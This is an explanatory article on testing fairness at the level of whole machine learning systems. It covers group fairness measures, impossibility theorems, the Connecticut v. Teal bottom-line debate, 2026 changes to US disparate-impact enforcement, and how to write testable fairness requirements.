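# Fairness as an acceptance criterion for whole machine learning systems

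## Background: products, fairness measures and acceptance tests

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how automated decisions affect different groups of people and when differences in those effects are wrong. These decisions include who gets a loan or a job interview, and whom a welfare office investigates for fraud. Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical measures of fairness, and most discussion of them concerns a single predictive model. But people usually deal with a product that combines one or more models with fixed rules, settings and human staff.

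An acceptance criterion is a condition, set in advance, that a system must meet for its owner to release it or keep it in use. A fairness acceptance criterion limits how much the whole system's outcomes may differ between groups.

### Models, components, systems and products

A model is a function that turns an input into a score, label, ranking or text. The function is learned, meaning that a training procedure derives it from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. A component is any separately built part of a product, such as a model, a filter, a rule or a human review step. The system is all the components working together under their real settings, with the people who operate them.

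A product is what an organisation sells or offers, and one product can be deployed as many systems. If two employers buy the same hiring software but set different cut-off scores and employ different recruiters, they run two systems, and a fairness result from one is weak evidence about the other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a model's estimate is often only an input to a larger decision process. A judge reads a risk score, a doctor reads a test result, and an advertising platform combines a click estimate with other information. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, in its chapter *Introduction*, describes a similar sequence in which somebody records measurements of the world as data, a training procedure turns the data into a model, and somebody acts on the model's predictions. People's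 responses to those actions can change the patterns the model was built to capture.

### Unit, integration, system and acceptance tests

Software engineers have long tested parts and wholes separately. A unit test runs one piece of code in isolation, while an integration test joins two pieces and checks that data passes correctly between them. For example, if an online shop offers a 10 per cent discount, a unit test might check that the discount function returns £45 for a price of £50. Suppose the function returns the amount in pounds but the payment module reads it as pence. Each passes its unit test, but the shop charges the customer 45 pence. An integration test of the two exposes the fault.

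A system test runs the complete shop, from search to receipt. An acceptance test, as described in KDnuggets' *Testing Your Machine Learning Pipelines* (2019), checks whether the shop does what its users need. In a commercial contract, the client and the developer would agree beforehand on the conditions for passing, for instance that 95 of 100 trial customers complete a purchase without help.

ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types* lists the five test levels in the standard syllabus for professional testers: component (the syllabus's name for unit), component integration, system, system integration and acceptance testing. When a team works through the levels in sequence, the conditions for leaving one level are often part of the conditions for entering the next. Passing component tests therefore qualifies a part for further testing but does not establish how the whole system will behave.

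Machine learning adds to this scheme. AT*SQA's *How to Test AI-Based Systems* adds two areas of testing, the input data and the model itself, and notes that an AI product usually has conventional components too. A test plan should cover all the components and then the whole system. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) has a section on acceptance criteria for AI-based systems. According to ISTQB, the syllabus's data tests include checks for bias and for how well the data represent the population.

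Everybody knows that the shop's discounted price should be £45, but there may be no agreed right answer for a single rejected job applicant. One rejection also cannot reveal a difference between groups, so a group fairness test has to count outcomes over many people.

### The harms at issue

Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, defines unfairness by its effect on people. The cause may be prejudice in past decisions or too little data about some group, and the two are hard to tell apart.

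Allocation harms occur when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information, as in hiring, school admissions and lending. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some people than for others, even if it withholds nothing. The usual example is face recognition with uneven accuracy. Representational harms concern how a system depicts people. The chapter *Fairness*, from a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in production, gives the example of language systems that systematically present doctors as men and nurses as women. Fairlearn also includes erasure, such as a text generator returning nothing when asked about female scientists of the 1800s.

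These categories overlap. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) point out in their lecture slides that failing to diagnose a condition is poor service and can also lead to an allocation harm, because the patient may go without treatment. The formulas below deal with allocation and quality of service, which are the easiest to measure.

### Measures from a confusion matrix

Most group fairness measures come from a confusion matrix, a table that compares decisions with true outcomes. Suppose a lender received 100 loan applications from each of two groups and could somehow learn which applicants would have repaid, including those it refused.

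| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive) | 40 | 24 |
| Approved, would default (false positive) | 10 | 6 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative) | 10 | 6 |
| Refused, would default (true negative) | 40 | 64 |

The base rate is the share of a group with the positive outcome, which here is repayment. It is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. The common measures are all ratios of the counts above.

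| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved, out of everybody | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| True positive rate | approved, out of those who would repay | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved, out of those who would default | 10/50 = 20% | 6/70 = 8.6% |
| False discovery rate | would default, out of those approved | 10/50 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |

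The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B it is 30/50, or 0.60, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule in US employment practice.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator, the number of people who got a loan and would default, and are easy to confuse. The false positive rate divides this number by everyone who would default, while the false discovery rate divides it by everyone who got a loan. The meaning of both rates also depends on which decision counts as "positive". For the lender, it is approving the loan, which is what the applicant wants. In fraud detection, it is flagging someone, so a false positive is an innocent person under suspicion. The chapter *Classification* in *Fairness and Machine Learning* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

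Calibration applies to scores, while the measures above apply to yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated within a group if about 80 per cent of the people in that group with a score of 0.8 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Suppose the lender's model gave each approved applicant a score of 0.8 and each refused applicant 0.2. In group A both scores are accurate, since 40 of the 50 approved applicants and 10 of the 50 refused ones would repay. In group B the higher score is also accurate (24 of 30), but only 6 of the 70 people with a score of 0.2 would repay, or 8.6 per cent, so the score is not calibrated for that group. The equal false discovery rates do not reflect this difference because they cover only approved applicants.

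The measures also differ in what a tester must know. To compute selection rates and impact ratios, a tester needs only the decisions and each person's group. Error rates also require the true outcomes, and a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Equalized odds and individual fairness

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these measures to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to it. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages matched. Second, it rules out even a perfect predictor where the base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 50 people in group A and 30 in group B, and the impact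 ratio would still be 0.60.

Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the decision to be statistically independent of the group once the true outcome is fixed. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. The invented lender satisfies equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 80 per cent in both groups, but fails equalized odds because its false positive rates are 20 and 8.6 per cent.

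All of these are averages over groups, and an average can look acceptable while the treatment of particular people is not. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a criterion for individuals: similar people should get similar chances. Let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions for applicant x. The criterion is

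D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of applicants,

where D is a distance between the two sets of probabilities. With the simplest choice of D, and a decision to approve or refuse, D is just the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, chances of 62 and 60 per cent comply, and chances of 62 and 40 per cent do not. A sharp cut-off does badly here. Two people one point either side of it have chances of 0 and 100 per cent, however alike they are.

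Defining d is difficult because it requires deciding which applicants count as similar for a loan or a job. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one, and wanted it to be open to public debate.

### Why the group measures cannot all be equal

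The lender's two columns could not have matched on every line. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an identity links the measures within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate and p the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is one minus the false discovery rate, and FNR, the false negative rate, is one minus the true positive rate. For group A the product is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the first, which depends only on the base rate. The lender could close the gap by approving eight more people in group B who would default. It would then approve 14 of the 70 people in that group who would default, or 20 per cent, and equalized odds would hold. But 14 of the 38 people approved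 in group B would then default, or 37 per cent, against 20 per cent in group A. The conflict between error rates and predictive value disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores, and showed that every measure can be nearly equal across groups only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Both papers grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found recorded reoffending rates in the data of 51 per cent among Black defendants and 39 per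 cent among white defendants. Both statements were true of COMPAS, which was possible because these rates were so far apart.

Adding more measures does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a finite list of fairness criteria can never certify a model as fair. If the data of the two groups differ at all, the model fails some criterion outside the list, even when the base rates are equal. A model can still be approximately fair, but it loses predictive power, and the loss grows with the gap in base rates.

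*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that the older theorems constrain only a single output. Calibration and equal error rates can coexist if calibration applies to a score and equal error rates apply to the decisions based on it. A system has many outputs, so a requirement for "equal error rates" is incomplete unless it specifies which output it applies to.

### A hiring product with three stages

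A hypothetical hiring product receives 20,000 applications, 10,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute such as sex. The product has three components, which run one after another.

A screening model scores every application against the basic requirements of the job. Applicants who score above its operating threshold (the score above which the deployed system acts) go forward, and the rest are rejected. A shortlisting model then scores the remaining applicants on how well they are likely to do the work and passes the stronger ones to a recruiter, who reads their applications and decides whom to hire. The recruiter is also a component of the system, and a tester can compute a selection rate for the recruiter's decisions just as for a model's.

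Being hired is the salient outcome, meaning the result that matters to the person affected. The two scores are intermediate results that most applicants will never see.

A component-level check of the screening model compares the share of each group's 10,000 applicants who pass it. The same check on the shortlisting model covers only the applicants who passed screening, and the check on the recruiter covers only those who were then shortlisted. A system-level test compares how many of the original 10,000 in each group were hired. A qualified applicant whom the screening model wrongly rejects is missing from both later checks, but still counts in the system-level test as someone who applied and was not hired.

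## What it means for a system, and not only a model, to be fair

An applicant to the hiring product either gets the job or does not, and may never learn which of the three stages decided it. The usual argument for testing whole systems starts there:

1. People suffer harm from outcomes, such as a lost job, a missed diagnosis or an insulting caption.
2. Outcomes depend on more than the model.
3. A test of the model alone therefore cannot establish that the outcomes are fair, and somebody has to test the outcomes of the whole system.

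The textbook chapter *Fairness* takes this position and treats almost all the hard fairness problems in such products as problems of the whole system. *Building Fair Products* (2024), from the accompanying course at Carnegie Mellon University, states that a team can measure fairness for a model, but people care whether the system does harm in its surroundings.

### What outcomes depend on

Settings are the easiest part of a system to overlook. Suppose the screening model in the hiring product gives scores from 0 to 100, and groups A and B each have 10,000 applicants. In group A, 5,000 applicants score above 60 and 2,000 score above 80. In group B, 4,500 score above 60 and 1,200 score above 80. An employer who sets the operating threshold at 60 gets an impact ratio of 0.90, while an employer who sets it at 80 gets 0.60 with the same model.

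A system's fairness depends just as much on what people do with the model's output. A classroom exercise in the Carnegie Mellon slides describes a model that predicts cancer at nearly equal rates, in 3.4 per cent of men and 3.6 per cent of women, but misses 64 per cent of the cancers in men and 13 per cent of those in women. The lecturers ask whether the model is fair enough to use, and the answer depends on how the clinic uses it. If doctors examine every patient as carefully as before and the model only adds warnings, men lose nothing, although women gain more. If the clinic sends home everyone the model clears, 64 of every 100 men with cancer go home without treatment.

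The premise that harm comes from outcomes is easier to dispute. *Fairness* distinguishes an equality view, which judges the decision procedure, from an equity view, which judges how results fall across groups. Someone who holds the equality view will not accept that good results are enough to make a system fair. They still have a reason to look beyond the model, because the threshold and the recruiter are also part of the procedure. But they will want to inspect every step as well as the overall result.

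In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blamed much misdirected fairness work on two basic methods of computer science. Abstraction means describing a part by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest, and modular design means building such parts separately. Both are useful in ordinary engineering, but Selbst and colleagues argued that they make technical fixes for unfairness ineffective, inaccurate and sometimes dangerous.

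*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* names five traps: framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism. The framing trap is to draw the boundary of the problem too narrowly, for instance around a risk score without the judge who reads it. The portability trap is to reuse a solution in a setting where it does not fit, as might happen with the two employers above. As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues proposed drawing the boundary to include people and institutions as well as technology.

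This seems to conflict with the advice in *Fairness* to break down a system's fairness requirements into requirements for each component, which is again modular design. The two are compatible if somebody also tests the assembled system. Each team then has requirements to work towards, but nobody treats meeting them as proof that the whole system is fair.

### A fair product with a biased model, and the reverse

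If fairness is judged by outcomes, a biased model could be part of a fair product. An earlier version of the lecture, *Building Fair Products*, raises this possibility with a program that captions photographs. A model that has learned gender stereotypes may call a man with a blood pressure monitor a doctor and a woman with the same monitor a nurse. The slides propose using "healthcare worker" for both. Users of this product did not need the distinction, and without it they never see the bias.

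A component-level check would still reject the model, while a system-level test of the captions would accept the product. The system-level test better reflects what happens to users, but its result holds only while the substitution stays in place. If a developer later uses the model's original labels to let people search their photographs for "doctor", the stereotype returns, and a team that recorded only the product's good result will not expect it. The component's result is therefore worth keeping even when the release decision does not depend on it.

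A product can be unfair even when its model is fair. *Fairness* illustrates this with Nick Lally's research on predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will occur. According to the chapter, officers tended to use a forecast as a pretext for investigating when it matched their biases, and ignored it otherwise. In that case, better forecasts would change little, and an audit that certified the model as fair could do harm by making biased police work look objective.

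The evidence for this case is weaker than the reasoning. The passages from Lally in the slides describe officers who doubted the software and showed no intention of using it during ride-alongs. These passages support the claim that officers ignored forecasts, but they provide little evidence about pretexts, and neither the chapter nor the slides compare police action across groups. An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model flags 100 streets in each of two districts and is right equally often in both. If officers act on 80 flags in one district and 20 in the other, the first gets four times as many patrols, but a test of the model alone would find no difference between the districts.

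### Where the system ends

A tester who accepts the argument still has to decide what to include, and the choice can change the verdict.

**Operators.** The easiest way to test the hiring product is to run old applications through the software and stop at the shortlist. This leaves out the recruiter, who may correct bias in the shortlist or introduce it. The Carnegie Mellon lecturers ask whether a human reviewer is unbiased and has enough information, context and time to detect bias. Testing this requires real recruiters making real decisions, which costs more than rerunning old applications, and the results will vary from one recruiter to the next.

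Many systems consult reference data while they run, such as a credit file or a watchlist of faces, which is separate from the data that trained the model. Suppose a police face search compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 900 people from group A and 100 from group B. Each comparison within a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, and false matches across groups are rare enough to ignore. An innocent passer-by then has about a 0.9 per cent chance of a false match if they are from group A, and 0.1 per cent if they are from group B. The model's error rate per comparison is the same within both groups, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the watchlist. A vendor that counts only its software as the system can truthfully report equal error rates, because the police compile the watchlist.

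**Later effects.** If a forecast sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will send more police again. The effect is less obvious for the lender that could equalise its error rates by approving eight more people in group B who would default. Those eight would have a default on their credit record the next time they applied. *Building Fair Products* cites simulation research from 2020 that also led to the warning that a model can appear to promote fairness in the short term but do harm over a longer period.

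Testers cannot observe a system's later effects before release, so a workable boundary for an acceptance test is the salient outcome and every component, person and record that helps determine it. The owner can try to predict feedback at the design stage and must watch for it after release.

Even at this boundary, a total can hide harm to some people because it adds gains and losses together. One step that is harsh on a group and another that favours it can cancel out, although the people the harsh step rejected get nothing from the favourable one.

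### Connecticut v. Teal

US employment law has dealt with this objection at length, above all in the Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Court extended this ban to disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, whatever the employer intended.

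Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional welfare supervisors for almost two years. To keep the post permanently, they first had to pass a written test, which 329 candidates took in December 1978. Black candidates scored 6.7 percentage points lower than white candidates on average, and the state set the passing score at 65, apparently to reduce the effect of that gap. All four failed and sued in April 1979, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and was unrelated to the job.

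More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, Connecticut promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the court of appeals called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
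|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the written test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 0.40 |
| Promoted, out of all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 0.59 |

The state accepted that the test fell short of the four-fifths rule. It argued that Black candidates had done better than white ones over the whole process, as the last row of the table shows, and that this "bottom line" should end the case. The trial court agreed, the court of appeals reversed, and the Supreme Court sided with the employees five to four.

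Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids an employer to classify employees in ways that deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. The majority read "opportunities" to include the chance to compete, which a person loses by failing a test, however well others in the group do afterwards. An employer also cannot defend wronging one person by pointing to its good treatment of others of the same race. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that would not hire women with preschool children. The rule was illegal unless the company could justify it as a genuine requirement of the job, even though women held 75 to 80 per cent of the posts in question.

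The majority did not declare the test unlawful. Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills that a welfare supervisor needs.

Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. He argued that a claim of intentional discrimination concerns how an individual was treated, while a claim of disparate impact has to rely on group statistics, so an employer must be free to respond with group statistics for the whole process. Since Black candidates had the higher promotion rate, Powell thought that finding an unfavourable impact on them meant ignoring reality. He also feared that employers would abandon tests, pay for expensive studies to defend them, or hire by quota.

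Powell also noticed a way around the ruling. An employer could combine the test score with other factors in one overall decision. There would then be no separate barrier to challenge, and only the final figures would count. Connecticut could have promoted substantially fewer Black candidates that way without liability.

White candidates were promoted at only 0.59 times the rate of Black candidates, so the process would have failed a system-level criterion that required a ratio of at least 0.8 for every group. However, the evidence for that gap is weak. If both groups had equal chances, a difference in promotion rates at least this large would arise by luck roughly one time in ten, whereas a difference as large as the one on the written test would arise less than one time in a thousand.

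### The bottom-line provision

Connecticut also cited the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 federal guidance that contains the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them jointly with other federal agencies. Under section 4C, the agencies usually will not take enforcement action over one component of a selection process if the total process has no adverse impact.

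This resembles the dissent's position but has a narrower purpose. The agencies described section 4C as a matter of "administrative and prosecutorial discretion" and said it did not settle the underlying question of law. Someone who lost a job because of one component could still complain to the agencies and go to court. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted these statements when it refused to treat the provision as a defence.

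An agency that cannot investigate every employer has good reason to begin with totals, but a rejected applicant does not, and the majority in *Teal* was right to distinguish the two situations. *The Bottom Line Limitation to the Rule of Griggs v. Duke Power*, a law review article, defends the outcome and also argues for rejecting the bottom-line theory even where most observers had assumed it would apply.

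The majority's reasoning shows why good overall results are not enough when testing a machine learning system. Twenty-two Black candidates failed the written test, and promoting more of the other 26 could not help them. If the test measured nothing relevant to the job, they lost their chance for no good reason, and a system-level test would have missed this.

The dissent shows what a component-level check can get wrong. A tester who checked only the written test would have wrongly predicted that Black candidates would fare worse in the promotions, and would have missed the effect on white candidates, which appeared only in the second stage.

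An acceptance procedure can use both levels in different ways. The total must meet a fixed pass mark. If there is a large gap at one step, the owner must show that the step measures something the decision needs, but the gap does not automatically block the release. The majority required something similar of Connecticut.

Powell's way around the ruling is a more practical problem now than it was in 1982, because software often combines many scores into a single ranking. If the hiring product did this, the screening model would have no pass rate to check, but a heavily weighted screening score could rule out an applicant just as a failed test would. A tester can still measure the score's effect by running the system with and without it and comparing who gets through.

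### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

Disparate impact has been part of Title VII since Congress added it in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out how a claim proceeds. The complaining party must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

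The law thus normally requires a claimant to identify a component. Under the 1991 Act, however, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for systems that blend many scores.

Federal enforcement has moved away from disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The EEOC had earlier committed to scrutinising AI in recruitment and hiring. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order makes it difficult for the agency to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. In December 2025, the Justice Department also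 removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds.

The opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, followed on 9 June 2026. Its conclusion is that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, because they allow liability without regard to likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. On its reading, Title VII reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Three limits follow:

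- Tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection with the job.
- The claimant must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices, caused the disparity.
- The claimant must also prove that an equally effective alternative with less impact exists.

The second limit changes who must find the component that causes an adverse impact. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer must do this if its total process has an adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel regards it as the claimant's task, which will be hard for an applicant who sees only a rejection from a hiring system with several models. In its announcement, the Justice Department said that employers could use aptitude tests and criminal-background checks without fear that different results between groups would be enough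 to violate Title VII.

The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told employers. Private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise, according to AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, so *Teal* still stands as precedent. People who complain to the EEOC will probably find it harder to succeed, CBS News reported.

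Former leaders of the enforcement agencies have disputed the reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the Justice Department relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

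The agencies have been withdrawing the guidance in stages. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive portions of the Guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. It had not issued that rule when the National Law Review described the plan. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records.

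The commission will also stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers, which it has used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. It voted 2–1 for the change in December 2026, according to Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

Employers who do test their systems can also face legal risk if they act on the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had racially discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. The city had discarded them because white candidates did better and it feared a disparate-impact suit, but it had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose one. The Court left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel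 now takes a stricter view and treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that redesigns a hiring system because it failed a test for racial disparity could be breaking the law, even if it set the criterion in advance.

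## Writing a fairness requirement that can be tested

First drafts of fairness requirements are often too vague to test. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan approval system that must ensure applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A tester cannot tell whether "fairly" refers to approval rates, false positives or something else. "Financial background" could mean income, employment history or place of residence, any of which can stand in for a protected attribute. Read literally, the requirement would even stop the lender from asking whether an applicant can afford the loan.

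### The parts of a requirement

Ramadan and colleagues want a fairness requirement to specify four things: whom it protects, which characteristics should not affect the decision, which attributes the system may use even if results then differ between groups, and which notion of fairness applies. Their example of an attribute the system may use is eyesight, since blind people may not take a driving test.

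A tester also needs numbers and a procedure. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) proposes a template for any quality requirement, with fields for the measurement, the target, the parts of the system it covers, conflicting requirements and the person responsible. Under version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard (2022), which sets internal rules for building AI systems, Microsoft also asks teams to describe the data they will test on. Adding the items needed for an acceptance decision gives a requirement with eleven parts.

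| Part | Question it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected population | Whose outcomes count? | A lender leaves out people who gave up halfway through the form |
| Protected attributes | Which groups does the test compare? | Testers compare men with women and never look at race |
| Salient outcome | Which result matters to these people? | A team reports similar risk scores while loan offers differ |
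| Measure | How do outcomes become a number? | Two testers reach opposite verdicts on the same data, as with COMPAS |
| Baseline | What does the test compare each group's figure with? | Nobody can say whether 52 per cent is good or bad |
| Pass mark | How large a gap is acceptable? | The owner decides after seeing the result |
| Rule for uncertainty | What if the sample is small? | A system passes or fails by luck |
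| Test data | Which cases does the test use? | The team picks cases that the system handles well |
| Operating conditions | Which settings and staff does the result cover? | Someone changes the cut-off score and keeps the old result |
| Owner | Who answers for the result? | Each team assumes that another one is checking |
| Consequence of failure | What happens if the system fails? | The organisation records the failure and releases the system anyway |

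The baseline can be the most favoured group, a fixed reference group or the process that the system replaces. A comparison with the old process shows whether a new system makes things worse, but a system can pass that test while preserving an old injustice.

Filling in every field does not guarantee a useful requirement. Habibullah and colleagues list a general definition of fairness as the ability of a system "to operate in a fair and unbiased manner", which is circular, though they expect each team to adapt it. Their worked example for a self-driving car sets a precise target of 99.99999 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy for a lane-detection model, but a team would probably need tens of millions of labelled images to check it.

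### A mortgage requirement, rewritten

Suppose a bank wants to use a risk model, some fixed rules and its own underwriters (the staff who decide on loans) to handle mortgage applications. It could replace the vague sentence with this one:

> The requirement covers everyone who submits a complete application for a mortgage on their own home and whose debt payments, with the new loan, would take up at most 40 per cent of their income. The bank will group these applicants by race, by sex and by the two combined, as stated on the form, and calculate the share of each group that receives an offer of the full amount within 45 days. Each group's share, divided by the highest share of any group, must be at least 0.80, and so must the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio. The test uses every such application in a three-month pilot at 20 branches, with the model, cut-off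 score and rules intended for release and with underwriters on their normal caseload. If any of these changes, the bank will repeat the test. The head of mortgage lending is responsible for the result. If the system fails, the bank will not extend it beyond the pilot, staff will decide applications without it, and a second underwriter will review the pilot's refusals.

The figures are invented, and choosing a pass mark is a problem of its own.

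Whether a system passes can depend on how the requirement treats uncertainty. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A receive an offer, and 104 of 200 in group B. The rates are 60 and 52 per cent, so the ratio is 0.87, which is above the pass mark. But the confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the sample, runs from 0.75 to 1.00, so the system fails under a strict rule that requires the whole interval to be above the pass mark. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.83 to 0.91 and the system would pass. Under a lenient rule that considers only the 0.87, a bank would release the system in both cases. When the sample is small, the strict rule puts the burden on the bank, while the lenient rule leaves the risk with the applicants.

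The 40 per cent limit determines which financial facts may count, but it also removes people before the ratio is calculated. If it excludes 10 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, the ratio will not reflect that difference. The bank should report how many people in each group the limit excludes and be ready to justify the limit, much as Connecticut would have had to justify its written test in *Teal*.

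Collecting the data may also be legally difficult. Ramadan and colleagues note that EU law requires bias audits of high-risk AI systems, while the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, in most cases prohibits collecting the sensitive data those audits would use.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

The mortgage requirement is about people and loans, and software alone cannot satisfy it. In a 1995 article called "The World and the Machine", the requirements engineer Michael Jackson separated statements about the world from statements about software. *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter in the Carnegie Mellon textbook, explains the idea with a smartwatch that detects falls:

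- A requirement describes what should happen in the world. When the wearer falls, the watch should call emergency responders.
- A specification describes what the software does with its inputs. Thirty seconds after it receives the input "fall detected", it should send the command to call, unless the wearer has pressed "I'm fine".
- An assumption connects the two. The motion sensor reflects how the watch really moves, the wearer entered the right contact, and responders answer the call.

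If the assumptions (ASM) and the specification (SPEC) both hold, the requirement (REQ) must hold too: ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ. If an assumption is false, the software can meet its specification and the requirement can still fail.

The textbook's example of such a failure is Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing, and the aircraft's software had to block it in the air. Because software cannot directly detect whether a plane is in the air, the designers assumed that a plane on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet and windy runway, neither was true for several seconds after touchdown, so the software blocked reverse thrust as specified.

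The mortgage system can fail in the same way. Suppose the bank specifies to its data scientists that the risk model must recommend approval for group B at no less than 0.90 times the rate for group A. The model recommends approval for 60 per cent of group A and 54 per cent of group B, a ratio of exactly 0.90. The bank assumes that underwriters overturn these recommendations equally often in both groups. If they overturn 5 per cent in each group and never approve anyone the model rejects, the offer rates are 57 and 51.3 per cent, and the ratio stays at 0.90. But if they overturn 5 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B, the rates are 57 and 43.2 per cent. The ratio falls to 0.76, so the system fails the requirement even though the model still meets its specification.

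An assumption can also fail inside the software. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one component checks customers for money laundering. It uses nationality and place of birth, which the law permits for this purpose, to produce a risk score. A credit model then uses that score to decide how much each customer may borrow. The credit team may have assumed that removing nationality from its own data solved the problem, but the risk score reintroduces that information.

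Besides false assumptions, a system can fail because the requirement is wrong, the specification omits a case, or programmers make a mistake. *Gathering Requirements* says that engineers spend most of their effort on programming mistakes, while wrong assumptions seem a much more pressing problem in discussions of fairness and safety. Kang's Carnegie Mellon lecture slides, *Requirements and Risks*, cite a 2007 US National Research Council investigation that attributed only 3 per cent of fatal software accidents to bugs in code. That figure predates most machine learning products and does not concern fairness, so it supports the claim only by analogy.

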